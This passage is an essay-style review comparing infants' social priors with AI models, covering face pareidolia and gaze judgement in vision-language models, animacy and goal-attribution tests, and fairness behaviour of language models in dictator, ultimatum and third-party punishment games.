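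The best-supported innate priors direct where a baby looks, so a text-only model has no use for them. But people argue about fairness constantly and may learn much of it from one another. If so, a model that learns about fairness from text draws on some of the same sources as a child, although the child also learns from experience, such as when a brother takes the bigger piece.

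## Faces and gaze in vision-language models

Newborns turn toward faces before they have had much chance to learn what a face is. Vision-language models have trained on so many photographs of people that their ability to recognise a face is weak evidence of a similar bias. More informative tests use objects that look like faces, or people whose eyes and heads point in different directions.

### Faces in objects

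People often see a face in an electrical socket or a piece of wood while knowing that nobody is there, an illusion called *pareidolia*. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected about five thousand web photographs of such objects and marked where people saw the faces. They tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on photographs of people. Average precision, a score that combines how many faces a detector finds with how often its detections are right, was 7.9% for one version and 2.8% for the other. Training on some of the illusory faces raised the scores to 33.9% and 27.1%. The detector could therefore learn to find such faces, but not from training on human faces alone.

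In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested six vision models on the same photographs. They cropped each photograph to the part that looks like a face and had each model label it as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Their main tests used faces that people had judged non-human.

A model that answers "human" may be responding to the arrangement of eyes and mouth, or it may give that answer to almost anything. To find out which, Chen and colleagues made three controls from each of 400 photographs:

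- **Scrambled:** the same region cut into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled, which keeps the colours and texture but destroys the arrangement.
- **Plain colour:** a patch of the region's average colour.
- **Background:** a crop from elsewhere in the photograph, away from any face.

Their measure of *selectivity* is a simple difference:

selectivity = "human" rate on face-like regions − "human" rate on the control

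LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, answered "human" for 59% of the face-like regions, 25% of the scrambled ones and none of the plain patches. The 34-point difference between face-like and scrambled regions suggests that its answer depends heavily on the arrangement. Rosa Salva and colleagues made a similar comparison by showing newborns and chicks a face beside a scrambled one.

Qwen2-VL, another open model, called a similar share of the face-like regions human (51%), but it also called 59% of the scrambled regions and every plain patch human. Its selectivity was therefore −8 points relative to scrambled regions and −49 points relative to plain patches. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 plain patches in a few words, it described a person in all of them, such as "a person standing in a room with a white wall". It also answered "human" when they gave it no image.

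| "Human" answers (%) | Face-like region | Scrambled | Background | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59 | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51 | 59 | 52 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19 | 86 | 28 | 31 |

SmolVLM comes closest to human judgement. It labelled nearly all real faces as human, but seldom illusory faces and almost never controls. CLIP, which picks the caption that best matches an image, favoured scrambled faces over intact ones. This seems to be partly because "none of the above" is a poor match for any picture. When the researchers replaced that caption with descriptions of things that aren't faces, CLIP favoured the intact regions instead.

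LLaVA's selectivity also depended on the wording of the question. The figures in the table come from a question that describes the labels as "a human face", "an animal face" and so on. With the bare labels, LLaVA labeled 11% of the face-like regions and 12% of the plain patches as human. When the question added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, those figures rose to 96% and 100%. It would be misleading to say LLaVA has the same bias as newborns, because their preference for faces doesn't depend on a question's wording.

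LLaVA also classified as human nearly half of the faces that people see as animals. Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn the word "face" from captions in which it usually refers to a person's face. If so, text has passed on a bias in how models label faces they have already found.

The study's three text-generating models are small, with about two to seven billion parameters, and none is recent. The test needs only a model's answers, so researchers could run it on the leading closed models too.

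### Face detectors that nobody designed

A network can respond to faces before it has learned anything. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) randomly set the weights of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the layer they studied responded more strongly to faces than to other things, including scrambled faces. The same units also responded to new sets of faces, so they weren't just reacting to peculiarities of the first set.

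But faces had no special status in these networks. Among the units that Baek and colleagues analysed in detail, 465 responded most strongly to faces and 772 to horns. In a larger test, they found units selective for 39 other kinds of object, such as gazanias, a kind of flower. They think random connections tend to produce units that respond to things with simple, distinctive shapes.

The face units did not drive any behaviour in the network, so the researchers had to train a separate classifier on labelled pictures to detect faces with them. A newborn's bias, by contrast, makes her turn her head toward faces. The result makes it more plausible that evolution needed little special wiring to produce a crude face detector, but it doesn't explain why babies look at the faces they detect.

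Baek and colleagues found that this selectivity declined when they trained the network on pictures without recognisable faces, and grew when they added faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from AlexNet's training data. The network still formed a less specialised group of face-selective units, and showed no significant deficit in telling faces apart. The monkeys whose keepers wore welding masks did not develop face patches, so an artificial network may be a poor guide to how a brain would develop without seeing faces.

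Learning can also produce illusions like ours. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained five networks of the same design on different tasks, with no built-in bias toward faces. Only the network trained both to identify individual people and to categorize objects relied on features such as "eyes" when it classified an object as a face. Hamilton and colleagues found that training RetinaFace on animal faces also helped it find illusory ones. This closed half of the performance gap between further training on human faces and training on illusory faces in one version of the detector, and less than a third in the other. They suggest that people see faces in things partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals. Even if that is right, pareidolia in a model would not show that the model started with a prior about faces.

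None of these experiments measures whether a network gives faces priority over everything else in a scene. *Guiding visual attention in deep convolutional neural networks* comes closer by comparing where people looked in photographs with the areas that most influenced how networks classified those photographs. An index of attention inside the face areas relative to attention outside them had a median of 2.74 for people and between 0.42 and 0.59 for three kinds of network. We would expect this if the networks used faces only as far as they helped with classification. But eye movements and influence on a classification are different measures, and these networks were image classifiers, not vision-language models.

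### When head and eyes disagree

*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell where someone is looking. The group includes Luo, Li and Deng, who developed the argument that models lack core knowledge. The researchers took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table, looking at one of two to four objects. In some he turned his head naturally, and in others he pointed his head and eyes at the same object. In the hardest ones, he kept his head pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to another. The model had to choose from a list which object he was looking at.

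The models did badly even when he turned his head naturally. With two objects on the table, GPT-5.2 was right 64% of the time, compared with 94% for people and 50% for guessing. With four, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 76% and 25%. The human figures come from an earlier set of 900 photographs of about the same difficulty. On that set, people averaged 89%, and 94 of 111 models did not do significantly better than guessing.

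When a man's head and eyes pointed to different objects and there were at least three to choose from, GPT-5.2 chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at, effectively ignoring his eyes. GPT-4o used his eyes somewhat but still relied mainly on his head.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2, and naming the objects for it from left to right raised its accuracy by only about two points. But models also did worse than people when head and eyes pointed the same way, so neglecting the eyes can't be their only problem.

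The experiment has two weaknesses as a comparison with people. The researchers did not deliberately point the head and eyes in different directions in any of the 900 photographs, so the human scores don't show how well people handle that conflict. The researchers also told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-5.2 did so. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, found that reasoning can matter a lot in a similar task. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, misjudged gaze direction by 48.5 degrees on average with a basic prompt, but by 30.7 degrees when it reasoned step by step after seeing two worked examples.

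Zhang and colleagues think the main cause of the head bias is the training data. In most photographs, people face what they are looking at, so a model can do well without using the direction of the eyes. To test this, they further trained Gaze-LLE on 70% of their photographs, including the earlier set. Gaze-LLE is a specialised gaze system built on a transformer, the type of network most language models use. On photographs it had not trained on, its accuracy rose from 16% to 34% when the head and eyes pointed in different directions, and from 65% to 77% when the man turned his head naturally.

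This suggests that the architecture doesn't prevent a network from using the eyes. But 34% is still poor, especially since the network reached about 98% on its training photographs, which showed the same few people as the test photographs. Gaze-LLE also isn't a vision-language model, so the case for blaming the data is stronger if extra training helps vision-language models too.

### Locating a target and recognising eye contact

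Extra training on gaze can help vision-language models tell what people are looking at. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures labelled with the targets of people's gaze, without changing its architecture. Its average error in locating the target fell from 0.215 to 0.110, as a fraction of the image's size. A person's error is 0.096. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VL4Gaze*, also found large gains from extra training, and concluded that an understanding of gaze does not emerge from general training on images and text.

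That conclusion may be too strong for newer models. In *LookAnything*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 33 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 0.237, compared with 0.131 for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.176 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers' own system, also called LookAnything and trained on gaze tasks, had an error of 0.094. The improvement between the two Gemini models could come from better general training or from more data about gaze.

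The leading models do better when the question is about a social relationship. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about pairs of people in a scene, and scored the answers by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the fraction of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the fraction of true cases that it finds. The specialised system in the table is MTGS.

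| F1 score | MTGS | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are they looking at each other? | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.667 |
| Is one looking at the other? | 0.847 | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.667 |
| Are they attending to the same thing? | 0.817 | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.667 |

GPT-5.4 had an average error of 0.164 when locating what a person was looking at, and Gemini had an average error of 0.131, compared with 0.096 for MTGS, a specialised system. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are much closer to specialised systems on social gaze than on locating gaze targets.

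The last column, which is not in their paper, limits this conclusion. The true answer was "yes" in half the cases, so always answering "yes" would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. GPT-5.4 closes 90% of the gap between that baseline and MTGS on whether two people are looking at each other, but only a third of the gap on whether they are attending to the same thing. The second question usually requires working out what each person is looking at, which is the skill that models lack.

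Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues suggest that the language model's knowledge of social situations may help it with the social questions, though they say this needs further testing. The models performed close to chance without the picture, so they need it, but they may not need to see the eyes in it. Two people who are looking at each other usually have their heads turned toward each other, so judging gaze by head direction, the shortcut that misled GPT-5.2, would often give the right answer here.

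Tang and colleagues included a task closer to what newborns see, asking models whether someone was making eye contact with the person wearing the camera. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 84.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 82.4%, almost as good as LookAnything at 84.7%. A head turned toward the camera is a useful clue here too. Newborns look longer at a face with direct gaze, whereas these models only had to say whether the gaze was direct.

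### What the three positions predicted

If text passes social priors on, models should be much better at recognising eye contact, which people often write about, than at judging the exact angle of someone's eyes, which captions rarely mention. The results of the gaze tests roughly fit this prediction. The models' tendency to call any face human also fits, if it comes from captions. But the tests measure what models recognise, so they don't show that text has passed on anything like a newborn's urge to look at faces.

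The view that models lack core knowledge correctly predicted that a model might discuss social life fluently and still fail at something as basic as telling where a person is looking. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that extra training after pretraining roughly halved Qwen's error, since a missing foundation should be hard to add so late. The comparison with infants is also weaker than it seems, because the newborn studies tested a preference for direct gaze, not an ability to work out which of four objects someone is looking at, and the models do well on the task most like the newborn one.

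Byrnes would expect models to recognise faces and eye contact without finding either rewarding. These results don't contradict his view, but they hardly test it, because the researchers' questions told the models what to look for. The random networks had a crude face detector but lacked the links to attention and reward that his theory requires.

A better test of the leading models would not mention faces. Researchers could show a model cluttered photographs and ask it to do something unrelated, such as count the red objects. Some photographs would contain an illusory face in a corner, and others would have the same corner scrambled. They would then ask what else was in the picture. If the model mentioned the corner more often when the face was intact, across several wordings of the question, it would have something like an orienting bias, which it must have learned from images and text.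 If it mentioned both versions equally often but could identify the face when asked directly, it would have learned what faces look like without learning to prioritize them.

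## Telling agents from objects

People judge whether something can act on purpose by how it moves and what it does, as well as by whether it has a face. Someone who walks up to a cake probably wants it, but a ball that rolls up to it doesn't want anything. The difference is *animacy*, being alive or able to act on purpose. Language models have learned a fair amount about animacy from text, but when they have to use it to interpret a video, some do as well as people and others do no better than guessing.

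### People and forces in sentences

English seldom marks a noun as animate, but the verb is often a strong clue. A sentence that begins "The bridge was inspected by the" probably continues with a person, such as an engineer, and one that begins "The bridge was flooded by the" with something like a storm. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used such verbs to test four small open models. They built *minimal pairs*, sentence openings that differ in a single word, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the".

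Many next words would be reasonable, so they took at least 400 nouns for people and about as many for things and events. They then compared the average scores that the model gave the two groups (a score is the raw number that a model converts into a probability):

difference = average score for people − average score for things and events

A model passed a pair only if the difference was positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". A model that guessed at random on each sentence would pass 25% of pairs, and one that ignored the verb would pass none, because it would give both sentences the same answer. The models tested passed 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs.

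This rule probably understates how well the models tell agents from objects. A model whose difference falls from 3.0 after "examined" to 0.2 after "blinded" fails the pair, even though that is a large shift in the right direction. Some pairs are also poor. "The appeal was blocked by the" is classed as needing a thing or an event, but judges block appeals, and all four models barely distinguished it from "The appeal was reviewed by the". They distinguished "The tree was planted by the" from "The tree was choked by the" far more strongly. GPT-2 Small, from 2019, passed about as many pairs as the much larger and newer Llama 3.2 3B, so many of the failures may be due to the test.

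Punzo and colleagues then looked for a *circuit*, a limited set of connections inside the model that does most of the work. They ran the model on the "blinded" sentence but replaced the signals on some connections with those from the "examined" sentence. If those connections carry the distinction, the model should now favour people. *Faithfulness* measures how far it moves:

faithfulness = (*d* after the swap − *d* for "blinded") / (*d* for "examined" − *d* for "blinded")

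Here *d* is the difference defined above. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that *d* is 2 for "examined" and −2 for "blinded", and that the swap brings it to 1.4. Faithfulness is then 3.4 / 4, or 0.85, which was the threshold the researchers used. Qwen 3 4B reached it with 1.74% of its connections, and the other three models needed 7% to 13%. Random sets of the same size restored almost nothing. Disrupting only the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while no other group of 20 they tried reduced it below 0.58.

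The circuits only partly carried over to new material. With sentences from another test but the same nouns, GPT-2's circuit was right 95% of the time and Llama's 91%, but Qwen's, the smallest, only 33%. When the sentences changed and names replaced the nouns, the four circuits scored between 5% and 52%, although the complete models scored between 84% and 94%. The models must therefore have other ways of making the distinction, and none of these circuits is a general detector of animacy.

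The circuits may mostly reflect knowledge of verbs. The two kinds of verb already differ in the input to the model's first layer, and later layers turn that difference into a preference for one group of nouns. The animate group also contains only people, so the test doesn't show how the models treat other animals, such as dogs. Still, the transmission view predicts this sort of knowledge, because writing contains regular patterns in who examines and what floods.

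Language models respond to what a thing does in a story, as well as what kind of thing it is, when they treat it as animate or inanimate. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) gave models stories about animate objects, such as a peanut in love. The models came to treat the peanut as animate even when the context showing this was very short, though they did not adapt as well as people do. Infants are similarly flexible, but they go by what they see.

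### Woodward's experiment

Woodward's reaching experiment tested two rules that infants might use to predict where a hand will reach. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left, with another toy on the right, and then the toys changed places. A *same-object* rule predicts that the hand will now reach right, for the ball, while a *same-place* rule predicts that it will reach left again, for the other toy. The infants' looking times fitted the same-object rule. When a lifeless object made the movements instead of a hand, they had no clear expectation.

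Infants can attribute goals to things other than hands, even things they don't know to be alive. In a later study by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon, five-month-olds treated a box as having a goal after seeing it start moving across a table by itself.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, adapted Woodward's experiment for adults and vision-language models. In the animate videos, a character such as a girl or a dog enters and goes to one of two objects. The screen turns grey, and the objects reappear with their places swapped. The viewer then chooses which of two pictures shows what happens next. In the non-animate videos, a pendulum knocks something like a ball toward one of the objects. The researchers counted it as correct to predict that a character would go to the same object as before, and that a thing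 hit by the pendulum would go to the same place as before. Each of 200 adults watched one video, and eight models saw up to ten frames from every video.

The scores are easier to interpret after a small calculation. The two answers are always opposites, so a model that scores 94 on the non-animate videos chose the same object in 6% of them. Subtracting this from how often it chose the same object in the animate videos shows how much its answer depended on the kind of video:

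gap = animate score − (100 − non-animate score)

A model that always chose the same object would score 100 and 0, one that always chose the same place would score 0 and 100, and one that guessed would score about 50 on both. The gap would be about zero in all three cases.

| | Animate score | Non-animate score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
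| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |

Qwen 3.5 Plus used the same rules as people and applied them slightly more consistently. GPT-5.2 favored the same-object rule, which it applied to 84% of the characters but also to 42% of the things that the pendulum hit. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the same place, whatever was moving, but did so much less often for a girl or a dog than for a ball, so it partly distinguished agents from objects. Judged by the animate score alone, it looks worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was apparently guessing.

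The gap is large for each company's stronger model. For the weaker model it is close to zero, within the roughly 14 points that chance could produce with 100 videos of each kind.

Choosing the same place for a girl is a reasonable answer, because she makes only one trip before the objects swap. That is weak evidence that she prefers the cake to the bag, and a quarter of the adults also chose the same place. Woodward's infants, by contrast, saw the same reach repeatedly. The pendulum also appears only in the non-animate videos, so a model could get a large gap by reacting to the pendulum and ignoring what it hits. Videos of a pendulum knocking a girl sideways, and of a ball that starts moving by itself, would show whether a model responds to how something moves or to what kind of thing it is.

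### Recognising an agent without using the fact

Treger and Ullman also asked the eight models whether each thing in the videos was animate. The models were right 98% of the time on average, yet five of them scored between 35 and 53 on the animate videos. They could recognise that a girl is an agent, but this had little effect on where they predicted she would go.

A test of perspective-taking shows a similar gap between having a fact and using it. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with pictures of three blocks on a table, where a screen hid one block from a person on the far side, called the director. Asked which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71% of the time. When the director asked for "the largest block" and the largest was hidden from him, the correct choice was the largest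 one he could see. The models chose it only 12% of the time when they answered without reasoning first, and Gemini 3.0 Pro accounted for nearly all of those successes. The figure rose to 59% when they had to state what the director could see before choosing, so part of the difficulty for most of the models was in using what they knew. Adults also make mistakes when the largest block is hidden from the director, though less often.

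### Giving a network the concept in advance

If animacy is a foundation for later learning, as the core knowledge view holds, a network that has the concept should learn to predict behaviour from fewer examples. Treger and Ullman tested this by training pairs of networks on scenes like those in their videos. In each pair, one network received a description such as "cake, bag, girl", and the other received "cake, bag, animate girl". The second network had to learn from the examples what "animate" implied.

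With 320 examples, the network with the label reached perfect accuracy. The network without it stalled at about 80%, or at 87% with four times as many examples. In a second version of the task, the networks were first shown how each character behaved and then had to handle new characters. The network with the label quickly reached perfect accuracy again, while the other reached only 65%.

Another pair of networks learned about goals. One received descriptions such as "girl with goal cake", and the other had to infer from repeated examples that the girl always went for the cake. The first reached perfect accuracy and kept it with new characters and new goals. The second reached about 82% accuracy and fell back to chance when the characters and goals changed. It then learned the new ones faster than it had learned the originals.

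These comparisons somewhat favor the networks with the concepts. In the first task, the correct answer depends only on whether the mover is animate and where it went before, so the label supplies the hardest part of the solution. In the second task, the label identifies the object the girl will choose.

In a third, fairer experiment, both networks saw two extra frames that showed whether the thing could move by itself. One network first learned to sort movers from non-movers with only 320 examples, then learned the prediction task with 640 and was almost perfect. The other learned everything at once and scored about 60% with 640 examples and 85% with the largest set the researchers tried. The result supports the core knowledge view, and the experiment is a small version of the one that would best test it. But the researchers knew which concept would help and taught it with labelled examples,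 whereas children and models in ordinary pretraining have no such teacher.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) turned several infant experiments into a test for machines. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Eight short videos show how one shape behaves, such as always going to the same one of two objects. Two more videos follow, one in which the shape behaves as expected and one in which it doesn't. A network passes if its predictions are less accurate for the unexpected video. The three networks in the table were trained on about 22,000 sets of simpler videos.

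In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues later gave the same test to 58 eleven-month-olds, showing them selected videos over Zoom in 288 sessions. The last column gives results for a program described below.

| What the observer should expect | Infants showed it | Three networks (%) | Bayesian program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps going to the same object | Yes | 26–48 | 99.7 |
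| An efficient agent keeps taking short routes | Yes | 93–100 | 95–97 |
| A clumsy agent need not take short routes | No | 50–74 | 96.6 |
| A new agent may have other preferences | No | 48–50 | 99.2 |
| An agent may settle for second best if its favourite is out of reach | No | 74–82 | 99.7 |
| An agent fetches a key only when it needs one | No | 67–80 | 98.5 |

On the first task, Woodward's, two networks scored at chance (50%) because they tended to predict that the shape would go to the closer object. The third scored 26% because it had learned the same-place rule. The networks that Stojnic and colleagues tested also made the opposite prediction from infants on this task.

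The infants showed the expected pattern on only two of the benchmark's six tasks, and on one of those, Woodward's, the difference was barely statistically significant. Stojnic and colleagues have reasonable explanations for the other results. For instance, a shape that appears for the first time attracts attention whatever it does, and infants may not understand an unfamiliar key. But the networks did well on one of the two tasks that the infants passed, so the contrast between infants and machines depends mostly on the other. The networks were small and had been trained only on grid worlds, so their failures are poor evidence about current vision-language models.

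### Built-in assumptions about agents

The program in the last column comes from Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. It starts with two assumptions about every agent, that it has fairly stable preferences among objects and that it moves more or less efficiently toward the one it wants. The second assumption takes this form:

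probability of a move ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal that way)

β is the agent's efficiency, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a route that costs 4 steps or by one that costs 6. If β is 0, it takes either route half the time. If β is 1, it takes the shorter one 88% of the time, and if β is 2, 98% of the time. The program estimates β for each agent from the first eight videos, so it soon stops expecting short routes from a clumsy one.

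The program learns preferences just as quickly. Suppose it starts as if it had already seen the agent choose both objects once (the real starting values may differ). After the agent chooses the blue object eight times out of eight, the program calculates a probability of (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%, that the agent will choose blue again. Eight examples are enough because the program already assumes that choices reveal preferences. The networks had thousands of examples but never learned that assumption, or at least didn't apply it to new scenes.

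The program had advantages that infants don't. It received the positions of the shapes directly instead of extracting them from video, although a version that worked from three-dimensional scenes did about as well. Its designers also gave it the rules of the grid and knew what the benchmark would test. Its success shows that a few assumptions about agents are enough for these tasks, but not whether infants are born with those assumptions or whether a large model could learn them.

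### Moving triangles

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly everyone saw characters with motives. A three-year-old who watched a similar film described a daddy who chased a little one, failed to catch him and broke the house in anger. *When shapes are more than shapes* explains that a shape looks alive when it starts, speeds up or turns without anything touching it, and that even a single shape on an empty background can look alive. Newly hatched chicks seem to respond to some of the same cues.

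*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 100 new animations in this style. Two shapes might carry an object together, fight over it or get in each other's way. People identified a shape's goal from 36 possibilities 78% of the time, and correctly judged whether the two were friendly, neutral or hostile 89% of the time. A program called SIMPLE, which tries out possible goals in a physics simulator and keeps those that best reproduce the movements, came close to people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse, especially when the shapes competed for an object. A smaller network trained on such animations judged none of the competitions correctly, often mistaking a tug-of-war for teamwork because the shapes moved together.

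SIMPLE had an advantage because its simulator seems to be much like the one that produced the animations. The instructions to Gemini stated which shapes were creatures and which were objects, so Gemini's poor result shows that it had trouble working out what agents were trying to do, not whether it could have told agents from objects.

Zhang and colleagues gave nine models less help, asking them to describe clips in which one triangle coaxes or mocks another, chases it, or drifts about at random. Three other language models rated how much intention each description expressed, from 0 to 5. Descriptions of coaxing, mocking and similar behavior averaged 2.31, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study with human raters. The best models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, averaged about 3, and Grok 4.3 averaged 1. Descriptions of chases averaged 1.97 and those of random drifting 0.92, so the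 models did not treat all movement as intentional.

In further tests of four of the models, reversing the order of the frames barely changed their scores for the clips with coaxing and mocking, from 2.65 to 2.56. Given a single frame, the models still scored 1.96. Most of what they wrote about intentions therefore came from how the triangles were arranged, and almost none from the order of events. People, by contrast, judge such films differently when they run backwards.

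However, the models saw each 20-second clip as a grid of 16 stills, more than a second apart, which would hide many of the sudden starts and turns that make a shape look alive. Five of the nine models ranked the three kinds of clip in the right order when the stills were numbered, and none did when they weren't. Some models may also have noticed the coaxing but described it literally, since nobody asked them about motives.

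### Names and movements

A model can recognise a girl in one of Treger and Ullman's videos by her appearance and use what it has learned from text about how girls behave to predict that she will go back to the cake. A triangle has no such associations, so only its movement can make it seem alive. If models learn what an agent is mainly from text, they should do better with the girl than with the triangle. The results lean that way, but the two tests differ in so many respects that the comparison is loose.

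The view that models lack core knowledge also predicts trouble with the triangles, and it explains why a model might call a girl animate and then predict her path as if she were a ball. But it gives no reason to expect that the stronger model from each of the four companies would connect animacy with movement when the weaker one did not. As far as anyone outside those companies knows, none of the models was specifically taught about animacy early in training. That makes it more likely that models can learn the connection from ordinary training, though unevenly.

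Byrnes thinks detecting an agent matters because of the reactions it triggers. People who watch a circle struggle up a slope report feeling sympathy for it and wanting it to succeed. The studies of models measured only predictions and descriptions, so they can't show whether a model that recognises an agent also cares what happens to that agent.

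## Fairness in economic games, before and after post-training

Economic games come closer to testing a social drive than tasks like predicting where a girl will walk, because a player has to give up money to be fair or to punish someone who isn't. Language models that play these games share generously and object to other people's unfairness, often more than humans do. But money is of no use to a model, so its generosity is weaker evidence of a social drive than the same choice by a person, who ends up with less money.

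### Two games and a formula

In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum, say $100, and the other has to take whatever she gets. In the *ultimatum game*, the second player, called the responder, can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Many people share as dictators, and many responders turn down small offers, whereas players who cared only about money would give nothing as dictators and accept a single dollar as responders.

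In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this behaviour:

U = own payoff − α × shortfall − β × excess

U is how much the player values an outcome. The shortfall is how much less she gets than the other player, and the excess is how much more, so at least one is always zero. α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, and β measures advantageous inequity aversion.

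A responder who accepts a share *s* of less than half leaves the proposer with 1 − *s*, so her shortfall is 1 − 2*s*. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which has a value of zero. She accepts if

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

If α is 0, she accepts anything. If α is 1, she turns down any offer below a third.

When a dictator gives away a dollar, she has one less and the other player has one more, so her excess shrinks by two. That reduction is worth 2β to her. If β is above 0.5, it is worth more to her than the dollar she gave, so she keeps giving until the shares are equal. If β is below 0.5, she gives nothing. People in experiments are less extreme. In Christoph Engel's 2011 review of dictator experiments, the average gift was about 28% of the money, and many people gave something between nothing and half.

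### Generous and easily satisfied

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) estimated α at 0.454 and β at 0.542 for Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Gemma played ultimatum games for stakes of 2 to 10, with each set-up repeated 100 times. According to the formula, Gemma should accept any share above 0.454 / 1.908, or about 24%. As a dictator with $100, it would value an even split at 50 and keeping everything at 100 − 54.2 = 45.8, so it should give half.

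Corazzini and colleagues cite human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. People with those values would refuse offers below a threshold of 27% to 33% of the total. They would also mind being behind more than being ahead, whereas Gemma's estimates imply the opposite.

But both of Gemma's estimates are doubtful. As a responder, it generally accepted any positive offer. Someone who accepts 1 out of 10 can have an α of at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.2), or 0.125, which is far below the estimate of 0.454. Acceptance is much weaker evidence when the stakes are small, since accepting 1 out of 3 is consistent with any α up to 1. The estimate of β comes from Gemma's offers in the ultimatum game, where a purely selfish player might also offer nearly half to avoid a refusal.

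The dictator game removes that motive. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran both games on four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o gave away $50 of its $100 every time it was the dictator, and was always willing to accept $1 as the responder. The last row of the table shows what those choices imply.

| | α | Lowest share accepted | β | Best gift for a dictator |
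|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical estimates | 0.6–1.0 | 27–33% | 0.2–0.3 | Nothing |
| Gemma 7B, as estimated | 0.454 | 24% | 0.542 | Half |
| GPT-4o, from its choices | 0.01 at most | 1% | 0.5 or more | Half |

A person who played like GPT-4o would be extremely self-effacing. As dictators, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B also gave more than people did, but DeepSeek-V3 was no more willing than people to accept a low offer.

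The answers also depended on factors that the formula leaves out. When Wang and colleagues offered a menu of 21 amounts instead of letting the model name any amount, the average answer changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. Telling the model to act as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a mathematician, changed the lowest acceptable offer in 52% of tests. It would therefore be a mistake to treat α and β as fixed traits of a model, as economists sometimes do with people.

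### Punishing someone else's unfairness

GPT-4o seems to accept almost any unfairness to itself, but other models reacted strongly to unfairness between two strangers in an experiment in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points of her own could wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up a set number of points, which varied from 0 to 9. The researchers compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated observers run on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

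All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person would punish half the time, a model with 12 times the odds would punish 92% of the time.

People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment rose sharply between 15:15 and 16:14, then hardly changed up to 20:10. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, dislike of an unequal split grows in proportion to the gap, so each extra point of inequality should matter equally. The models behaved more as if they were following a rule to punish any unequal split.

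The models were also less sensitive to the price of punishing than people were, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. Liu and colleagues conclude that models put emotion ahead of cost, partly because models were more likely to punish when asked to rate their feelings before deciding. People were too, but the effect was larger in three of the four models. However, a model that has just rated its feelings about a split as very negative has that rating in its context when it decides, and punishing is more consistent with it. An even simpler explanation for the weak response to price is that a model has no use for the points.

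### Dividing things on other people's behalf

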